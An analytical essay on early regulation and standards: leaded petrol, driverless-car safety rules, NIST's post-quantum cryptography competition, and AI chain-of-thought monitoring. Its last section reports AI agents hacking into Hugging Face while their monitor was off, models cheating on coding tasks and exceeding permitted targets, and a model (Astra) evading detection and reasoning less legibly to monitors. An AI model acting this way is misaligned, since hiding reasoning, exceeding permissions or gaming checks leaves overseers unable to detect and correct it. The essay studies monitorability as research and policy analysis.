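Controls on leaded petrol were delayed for longer. The US Surgeon General held a conference on it in 1925, after workers making the additive died. An expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but urged further study, which the government left largely to industry. McFarland and colleagues (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, estimated that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about two and a half points per person on average. They inferred childhood exposure before 1976 from petrol use, because national blood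 surveys did not yet measure lead. Their total covers decades of exposure, so it does not show how much of the loss an earlier ban would have prevented.

### Safety standards that assume a driver

The safety standards have become an obstacle to self-driving cars. Although the 1966 law called for performance standards, officials wrote many of them for cars with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, sets stopping distances but also requires a foot control. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that nobody writing standards in the 1970s, 1980s or 1990s had imagined a vehicle that could drive itself (Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026)).

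Companies could avoid the problem by adding self-driving equipment to ordinary cars, as Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, did. That choice had other advantages, such as letting a human take over during tests. General Motors provides clearer evidence that the rules influenced design. In 2022 it applied for permission to deploy the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel. It had received no decision when it dropped the vehicle in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of using a more conventional car.

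NHTSA can exempt a limited number of vehicles from its standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, at first certified that its vehicle met those standards, even though it had no steering wheel or pedals. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever U.S. Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) reports that the agency closed its investigation after Zoox agreed to withdraw that claim, and allowed the vehicles on public roads for research and demonstrations.

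In July 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox a commercial exemption to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, under what Smart Cities Dive describes as enhanced oversight. *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the exemption covers eight standards, including those for brakes and windscreen defrosting. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that its vehicles were safe.

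Tesla took a different approach with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified the car as compliant with federal safety standards without seeking an exemption, and began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One issue is whether Tesla decided that some standards did not apply to its car. Tesla has continued to expand the service during the audit.

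NHTSA has also been changing the standards themselves. In 2022 it adapted its crash-protection rules to vehicles without manual controls. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and in October it proposed letting such cars control their own turn signals and display a cyan light while driving themselves. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) criticised the October proposal as suited to Tesla. By early December the agency had proposed amendments to six standards, and Morrison expected to issue final rules soon (IT之家, *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*, 2026). NHTSA says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes updating the standards.

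Regulators elsewhere are still writing rules for human drivers. In *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, Popa (2026) contrasts the American proposals with a new European Union requirement for a camera that watches the driver. This requirement makes sense for the cars most people will buy for years to come, but regulators may later have to amend it for driverless cars.

Removing old requirements is easier than deciding what should replace them. A car without a driver doesn't need a brake pedal, but the old standards relied on licensed humans to notice pedestrians and obey traffic signals. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledged its limited authority over autonomous vehicles and the lack of performance requirements for them. The agency is working with an industry consortium on a first standard for driving competence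 and has begun pilot tests at simulated junctions. Meanwhile, it can investigate unsafe behaviour and seek recalls. Most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars travel, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

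## Post-quantum cryptography: standards built early and meant to be replaceable

In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that even a large quantum computer should be unable to solve. Nobody had yet built a quantum computer large enough to break the older methods, so the standards are a useful example of preparing a defence before the threat exists. They differ from oversight such as reactor licensing because they protect data and do not help anyone monitor what a technology's makers or users do.

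The architecture in this case is the public-key algorithm a system uses, including the mathematical problem that makes the algorithm hard to break. Public-key algorithms let two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. They also produce digital signatures, such as those on the X.509 certificates that identify websites.

### The threat from a large quantum computer

Most public-key cryptography in use relies on one of two mathematical problems being hard to solve. To break RSA, an attacker must find the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which needs much smaller keys, relies on a different problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Such a computer would do much less damage to ciphers in which both sides already share a secret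 key.

Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), says that adversaries are already doing this. Suppose a hospital uses RSA encryption to send a medical record in 2026, and the record must stay private for 30 years. RSA is adequate only if nobody builds such a computer before 2056. If the hospital takes until 2031 to replace RSA, the last records it sends under RSA must stay private until 2061.

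Replacing signatures is usually less urgent, because a forger would need a quantum computer while people still trust the old signature method. The exception is equipment that checks software updates with an algorithm fixed in its hardware. A satellite or industrial controller might rely on that algorithm for decades.

The information problem in the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early, was therefore unusually mild. Cryptographers knew from 1994 which methods would fail, but not when, and they knew much less about which replacements would be safe.

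### NIST's open competition

NIST invited proposals in December 2016. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST received 82 by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 into the first round. NIST put the designs online so that anyone could look for weaknesses. It kept 26 candidates in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 were finalists, which NIST thought most likely to be ready soon. The other eight were alternates, some of which needed more study.

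Security was NIST's most important criterion. The new algorithms had to resist attacks from ordinary computers as well as quantum ones. NIST also compared cost and performance, including each algorithm's key sizes and speed on both large processors and small chips. The last criterion covered other characteristics of the algorithms and of the software and hardware that would run them.

In July 2022 NIST chose four algorithms, three of which became standards in August 2024. It continued to study other ways of agreeing on keys, and in March 2025 it chose HQC as a backup.

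| Algorithm | Purpose | Mathematical basis | NIST's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) | Agreeing on keys | Structured lattices | Standard, 2024 |
| ML-DSA (formerly Dilithium) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Standard, 2024 |
| SLH-DSA (formerly SPHINCS+) | Signatures | Hash functions | Standard, 2024 |
| FN-DSA (formerly Falcon) | Signatures | Structured lattices | Chosen 2022, still a draft in mid-2026 |
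| HQC | Agreeing on keys | Error-correcting codes | Chosen as a backup, 2025 |

### How Rainbow and SIKE failed

Researchers broke two of the 15 remaining candidates in 2022, both with ordinary computers. Rainbow, a signature method from 2005, relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It produced signatures of about 66 bytes, almost as short as those from elliptic curves, and was one of three signature finalists. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an attacker could recover the private key for Rainbow's smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop.

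SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, used maps between elliptic curves, an idea from 2011. The public keys of its smallest version were 330 bytes, or 197 when compressed. NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round at the beginning of July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's users had to publish extra information about their secret maps, and the attack used a 1997 theorem to work out the secret from that information.

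That theorem had been available throughout SIKE's existence. Years of review are therefore weaker evidence of security than they appear, because reviewers may not know the branch of mathematics that breaks a design.

If NIST had made SIKE its only standard in 2020, perhaps because of its small keys, anyone who had recorded messages protected only by SIKE could have read them from August 2022, without needing a quantum computer. Replacing SIKE would have protected new messages but not those already recorded. If Rainbow had been the only signature standard, attackers could have forged software updates and website certificates that relied on its smallest version. Larger versions would have resisted the attack for longer, but even the smallest version's public keys were about 160 kilobytes, and manufacturers might have had to replace devices that had that version built in.

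NIST was not close to standardizing either flawed scheme. SIKE was only an alternate, and NIST had two other signature finalists. The slow schedule gave researchers time to find these faults, but it also meant that almost eight years passed between the call for proposals and the first standards. During that time, anyone collecting encrypted data to decrypt later could keep doing so.

### Several mathematical families

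One defence against a premature choice is to standardise algorithms that rely on unrelated mathematical problems, so that a single discovery cannot break them all. Three of the four algorithms NIST selected in 2022 (ML-KEM and two of the three signature methods) rely on structured lattices, so the selection was less varied than its length suggests.

Many lattice problems resemble school algebra, where the task is to find unknown numbers from a set of equations. A computer can do this easily if it has enough exact equations. No known method can do it in a practical time if there are hundreds of unknowns and each answer contains a small random error. In a structured lattice, the equations follow a repeating pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster but might also help an attacker.

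NIST had an unstructured alternative, FrodoKEM, and dropped it in 2022. At a similar level of security, FrodoKEM's public key is about 15,600 bytes and ML-KEM's is about 1,200. Two computers using HQC, the backup, exchange roughly six times as much data to agree on a key as they would using ML-KEM.

Variety has greater drawbacks for signatures. A typical secure connection to a website involves five signatures and two public keys: one signature and one key in each of two certificates, two signed receipts from public certificate logs, and the site's signature on the current connection. With a common elliptic curve, these take up 448 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA increases the total to 14,724 bytes. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so it would stay secure if lattice-based schemes were broken, but it needs at least 39,344 bytes and takes longer to produce each signature.

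NIST therefore kept looking for other signature methods. It opened a process for them in 2022 and advanced nine candidates to a third round in May 2026. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* describes the aim as diversifying beyond structured lattices. Four of the nine belong to the same broad family as Rainbow, and another, SQIsign, uses maps between elliptic curves, as SIKE did. The 2022 attacks broke particular designs but did not rule out every design based on similar mathematics.

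### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid combines an old method with a new one. Two computers agree on one secret using an elliptic curve and another using ML-KEM. They mix both secrets to make the key for their conversation. An attacker who learns only one secret still cannot calculate the key.

Combining the old method with the new one adds little data. In the most common hybrid, the two computers exchange 2,336 bytes to agree on a key, and the elliptic curve accounts for 64 of them. The main drawbacks are the extra software to write and check, and some additional calculation. The NSA had long preferred ML-KEM alone, partly for simplicity.

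In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, tried SIKE on real web connections in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve method. Because of the second method, the 2022 attack on SIKE did not by itself expose those connections. A hybrid cannot help if both methods fail, and if the new method turns out to be weak, old messages remain open to a future quantum computer.

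### Cryptographic agility

Cryptographic agility means building a system so that its operators can replace an algorithm without replacing the whole system. Computers can negotiate which algorithm to use at the start of a connection, and programmers can keep the cryptography separate from the rest of the software. To replace an algorithm everywhere, operators also need an inventory of where they use it.

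This flexibility costs money before anyone needs it. The NSA advises buyers to make sure equipment has spare processing power, memory and capacity for future algorithms. Some older devices cannot accept updates, so their owners will have to buy new hardware.

Agility can also create a weakness. If a system still accepts an old algorithm, an attacker may trick both sides of a connection into choosing it. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some browsers and websites to use the weak "export-grade" encryption left over from American export controls. Operators must therefore be able to switch off old methods as well as add new ones. Valsorda (2026) argues in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that signatures likewise remain insecure while a system trusts even one vulnerable source.

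### How far the switch had got

Key agreement changed quickly where a few companies controlled the software. Google's Chrome browser began using hybrid post-quantum key agreement by default in 2024, before the standard was final. That November, it replaced its draft version of Kyber with the finished ML-KEM. By October 2025, Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement. That figure covers only connections between users and Cloudflare, so it is a poor guide to adoption in hospitals, factories or the internal networks of banks.

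Post-quantum signatures were much further behind. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, wrote in December 2026 that the signature standard ML-DSA was "nowhere near as available" as the common hybrid for key agreement. Two computers can start using a new key-agreement hybrid as soon as both have the software, but a new signature scheme requires certificate authorities, browsers, websites and equipment makers all to change. Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which slows connections.

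### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that an unreleased AI model had found in the mathematics of lattices. The most important was a quantum method for attacking certain structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the method fell far short of breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

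The new method is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the number of steps it takes grows much more slowly than expected as the lattice's structured components get larger. If an attack's steps doubled each time a component's size, *n*, rose by one, increasing *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply the steps by a number with 78 digits. A simple quasi-polynomial attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, so the same increase would multiply them by only about 131,000.

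Anthropic's formula has a larger exponent than this simple example, and the attack would take too much computation to be practical at the sizes people use. The panel estimated that breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1,000 (a 302-digit number) quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are still impractical. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the new method does not directly undermine the way they scale.

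The panel expected the attack to improve but did not know whether improvements would make the standards easier to break. It advised people to continue switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources than the new ones would require. It also recommended hybrids, agile systems and the highest security level each application can support. NIST assessed the research and said it remained confident in its standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic described itself as "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run.

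These results strengthen the case for a variety of designs. The attack exploits the structure that made ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical foundations of those lattices. The panel urged NIST to standardise more designs "even at some cost in efficiency". FrodoKEM, which NIST had dropped four years earlier, is one less efficient alternative.

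### The undisclosed weaknesses

In a separate case, US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptographic systems already in use. The agencies said these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Neither the companies nor the government named the vulnerable algorithms.

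The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two that are larger than 256 bits, but did not list RSA. Valsorda inferred from this that the weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves, which are among the most common on the internet. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so a method missing from its approved list is not necessarily insecure. The security expert Bruce Schneier also reported hearing from a reliable source that researchers had broken one of these curves, but added that cryptographers may call a curve broken if an attack on it is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical.

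Engineers kept the elliptic curve in hybrids mainly in case ML-KEM failed. But the curve in the most common hybrid is one of those Valsorda suspects. If Valsorda is right, ML-KEM may now be protecting connections against a failure of the older method instead. NSA's new advice accepts this hybrid, and Valsorda attributes that to the urgency of the change and the hybrid's wide availability.

The secrecy has made it harder to judge how quickly to act. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that a rushed change will cost more than a planned one and may take important systems out of service. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed security clearances for future work. Such restrictions might keep an attack from spreading, but they would also limit the open review that exposed the faults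 in Rainbow and SIKE. The review panel had asked the companies to share their findings, including which systems resisted attack.

### The accelerated deadlines

Governments and companies had already shortened their schedules because of quantum computing. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) led to separate federal deadlines for key agreement and signatures. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these apply to agencies' high-value systems. The earlier federal target was 2035.

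| Organisation | Required or planned change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Move its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Post-quantum key agreement in high-value systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Post-quantum signatures in high-value systems | 31 December 2031 |

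Of these dates, only the one for Anthropic and OpenAI is a response to the newly found weaknesses. The companies had expected their move to take several more years. NIST (2026) has urged organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and intends to publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

The discoveries show the value of having a replacement ready. When US officials called for a faster change, they could direct people to finished standards and software that many browsers already used. If the same weaknesses had been found in 2016, NIST would have had no post-quantum standard to recommend. NIST might have finished one faster in an emergency, but researchers would have had less time to reject designs like SIKE. A standard doesn't protect a system until somebody installs it, and for signatures most of that work remains.

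### Whether the standards kept other designs available

NIST started early enough to influence which designs would replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2016 dozens of designs were competing, and few people depended on any of them. But for the internet as a whole, post-quantum cryptography is a retrofit, because billions of devices already used the older methods.

NIST's decision affected which algorithm people adopted. OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control computers remotely, made a hybrid with a different lattice algorithm its default in April 2022. Three years later it switched to a hybrid with ML-KEM, and its developers cited NIST's approval and the new hybrid's greater speed. South Korea ran its own competition and in 2025 chose four other algorithms. Three of them also use lattices, which suggests that lattice algorithms would have done well without NIST because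 they are efficient, though ML-KEM itself would have been less common.

NIST also avoided a mistake it had made with its OSI purchasing rule, which required agencies to buy products before many of the standards were complete. Candidates in the cryptography competition had to include working software, so engineers could test them before NIST chose.

An algorithm is easier to replace in software than in hardware. Google replaced Kyber in Chrome through a routine update, and OpenSSH's developers changed its default algorithm in a new release. A manufacturer that hardwires ML-DSA into a device cannot do this if the algorithm fails. Buyers who must choose quantum-resistant equipment starting in January 2027 therefore also need to ask whether its algorithms can be updated, because a flaw found later could otherwise be permanent.

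## Reading an AI model's reasoning: did an early oversight tool influence model design?

The most capable AI models write out intermediate steps in words before answering or acting. Developers monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model is about to deceive someone or exceed its instructions. Unlike the post-quantum standards, this monitoring reveals some of what a system is doing, so it is a more direct test of whether early oversight can influence design.

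In July 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies asked developers choosing an architecture to consider monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing or will do. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. According to a news report two days earlier, Astra used a design that lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down.

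### Why models write out their reasoning

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers that perform calculations. The last layer predicts the next token. In a single pass, results only move up the stack, so the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do one after another. Researchers call this limit the model's depth.

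A model can get past the limit by writing. Each token it writes is fed into the first layer on the next pass, and the calculation continues from there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text as a form of working memory that a transformer needs for sufficiently difficult tasks.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that must be done in order. The model needs ten passes, so it must write at least nine intermediate tokens to carry the work from one pass to the next. Real layers do not each do exactly one step, and real models often write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, but the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps a model can do in one pass.

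A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still write something people cannot understand. But models learn from huge amounts of human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. Developers also train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without grading the reasoning, so training puts little direct pressure on models to make their reasoning look innocent. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

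Models often write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. This helps monitors, but further training could make models stop doing it. The text is also an incomplete record, because some of the computation happens inside the model's layers and is never written out. A model may even reach an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it.

The monitor is usually another language model. It receives the AI agent's task, chain of thought and actions, along with a description of the behaviour to look for. If it flags a problem, the system can block the action, substitute a safer one or alert a person. The chain of thought is most useful when an action is ambiguous. An agent that deletes a log file may be tidying up or hiding a mistake, and its chain of thought may reveal which.

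### How recurrent depth reduces the need to write

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times for each token. If the 100-layer model in the example runs its whole stack twice, one pass covers 200 steps. The model then needs five passes instead of ten, and at least four intermediate tokens instead of nine. If it runs the stack ten times, it can finish all 1,000 steps in one pass and answer without writing any reasoning.

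During these loops, the intermediate results exist only as activations, long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly. Researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese". A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but the more often it loops, the less it needs one. Some experimental models go further and pass activations from one step of reasoning to the next with no text in between. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that a leading model uses such a design.

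Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that looping is commercially attractive because it gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. Text is also a narrow channel, since a token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most about 18 bits of information, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers.

### The hardware lottery

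The idea that tools can determine which designs succeed has a well-known source in computing, the computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. It argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker's main example was neural networks. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran it too slowly. The approach took off around 2012, after researchers began using graphics chips developed for video games.

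AI models' reasoning is readable partly because transformers happened to suit the available hardware. The recurrent networks that preceded them passed an internal state from each word to the next, so they had to work through a training text in order. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips. Engineers adopted transformers because they trained faster and performed better, not to make AI easier to oversee. But the change also removed the loop through which a network could keep reworking an unwritten result from word to word.

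Oversight tools could have an effect similar to the one Hooker described for computing tools. A company that has built its monitors and safety tests around readable text can check another model of the same kind with fairly little extra work. The company would need new tools for a model that reasoned mostly in activations. In Arthur's terms, this extra work is an early disadvantage for one design, though it matters little if that design is much more efficient.

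### From a joint request to routine tests

The July 2025 paper had 41 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. They asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. They also asked developers considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought to decide whether to proceed and, if they released the model, to explain the decision in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. They did not ask anyone to rule out such an architecture.

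In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. They fall into three groups:

- In some, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer.
- In others, experts list the valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor must identify which one the model used.
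- The rest concern something researchers can measure independently, such as whether a model cheated on a coding task. The monitor must predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

*Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 80 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

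In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The method had gaps, including very low scores on a test of reasoning about flattery.

OpenAI also trained a family of models using amounts of computing that differed by up to a hundredfold. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computing to answer each question and was slightly less capable. OpenAI called this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, but developers could use it to compare the drawbacks of oversight with those of other safety measures.

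The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability in January 2026. Davies and Bearman cite it as evidence that most of these developers consider monitorability important. Any norm the brief expressed was voluntary, and each company still had reason to worry that a competitor would gain by ignoring it.

In March OpenAI added a test of controllability, which is how well a model can change its chain of thought on instruction. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, with instructions such as "reason only in lowercase letters". OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time. Low scores are reassuring because a model that cannot follow harmless instructions about its reasoning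 probably cannot disguise it well either. OpenAI began publishing both measures in its system cards, and in April Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) publicly released most of the earlier test data with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

OpenAI had also committed not to train its leading models directly on the content of their reasoning, since this could teach them to write text that merely looks safe, but it accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training. The norm against grading did not prevent this error, but it did prompt an investigation, in which OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the error would otherwise have caused.

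### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news outlet *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed it. Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the July 2025 paper, which asked for disclosure. Constantin notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*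 (2026) that under a European code of practice, this disclosure takes the form of a report to regulators.

Pachocki's figure is serious evidence against the strongest fears. In the earlier example, doubling the depth still leaves a minimum of four intermediate tokens, down from nine. A model with twice GPT-4's depth would still have to write out much of its reasoning on a long problem.

But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. The figure is also a poor measure of how much a model achieves within that depth. If two people can each do ten steps of arithmetic in their heads, the one who knows more shortcuts will solve harder problems without paper.

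Hashim reports that some critics objected to any move in this direction and wanted a norm that developers should never trade monitorability for performance. Such a rule is simpler to enforce than a limit, because a company that accepts twice the depth today may accept four times as much in its next model. But it would also prohibit designs with a negligible effect on monitoring.

### What OpenAI disclosed

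OpenAI confirmed that monitorability declined, whatever the cause. The system card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the chain of thought contained less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. If Astra differed only in writing less, we would expect the two models to score similarly on outputs of similar length. Astra's lower scores suggest that the text itself had become less informative.

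Controllability rose from 16.1 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to, although OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

None of these results shows that recurrent depth caused the decline, because they compare whole models, which may also differ in size, data and training. Even if OpenAI confirmed the architecture, outsiders would still need a comparison between looped and ordinary models that were otherwise alike.

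OpenAI released Astra with additional safeguards. It isolated the model more strictly during development and encrypted saved copies of it. It also extended monitoring to all external uses in which Astra operates software tools, which it said required significant computing power.

OpenAI also argued that Astra was better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, less incriminating text there would have reduced them even without better behaviour.

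Evidence based on actions is more convincing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model is given a difficult or impossible task and may try to go beyond the target it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI normally applies, and Astra never did. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

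### The monitor that was not running

The test drew on a real incident from earlier in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

If OpenAI is right, the agents' reasoning was readable enough for a monitor to catch them, and the failure was that OpenAI had not switched the monitor on. OpenAI is judging its own system, which was not running at the time, but the claim is plausible given how well chain-of-thought monitors performed in the December 2025 evaluations. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever Astra-based models use tools internally, and the monitoring alerts staff who can stop the work.

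The incident also complicates the dispute over Astra's design, because a company can lose the benefit of readable reasoning without changing the architecture. Vodafone Greece, similarly, had wiretapping functions in its switches but not the program that would have logged their use. Davies and Bearman's framework excludes how much activity a monitor covers, although they note that testers have found weaknesses there too. A developer could therefore report excellent monitorability and still miss an incident in an unmonitored part of its system.

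### What makes models harder to monitor

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined four possible causes of the decline: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models. In pretraining, the initial stage, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards successful answers or actions.

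The study used two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model could solve problems without a chain of thought. A model that can solve problems this way has less need to write out its reasoning. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase controllability. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that as models became more intelligent, they would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

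This conclusion was more pessimistic than the one OpenAI had reached a year earlier. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in two large training runs. In March 2026, it reported that controllability fell by more than a factor of ten while one small model went through such training. The results concern different models and measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they show that a reassuring finding about this tool can quickly become out of date.

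OpenAI measured pretraining quality by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text (lower is better). A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, and argued that architectural changes can add to the effect.

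OpenAI's published perplexity scores may explain why readable reasoning seemed so dependable in 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. During those years, most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training, including teaching models to reason in text. Pretraining then began to improve again. Comparisons over time need caution because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and admits that it tested on a small amount of data.

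If better pretraining reduces models' need to write out their reasoning, a ban on recurrent depth would only slow the decline. Developers could avoid this effect only by giving up one of their main ways of improving models. *The Information*'s report concerned only OpenAI, but other companies' experience also suggests a broader cause. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

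The AI Security Institute, a government body, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. In December 2026 its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The institute's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had considered in May how this could happen, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities.

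### What three developers disclose

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They started with 21 candidate indicators and scored each from one to five on criteria such as how informative it was, whether outsiders could verify it and how willing companies would be to report it. They then chose one indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on:

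| Indicator | What it helps to establish | Disclosure by each of the three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to chains of thought and details of the architecture | Whether the model still needs to write out complex reasoning | Partial |
| Naturalness | Whether people can read the text | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Whether the text matches the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
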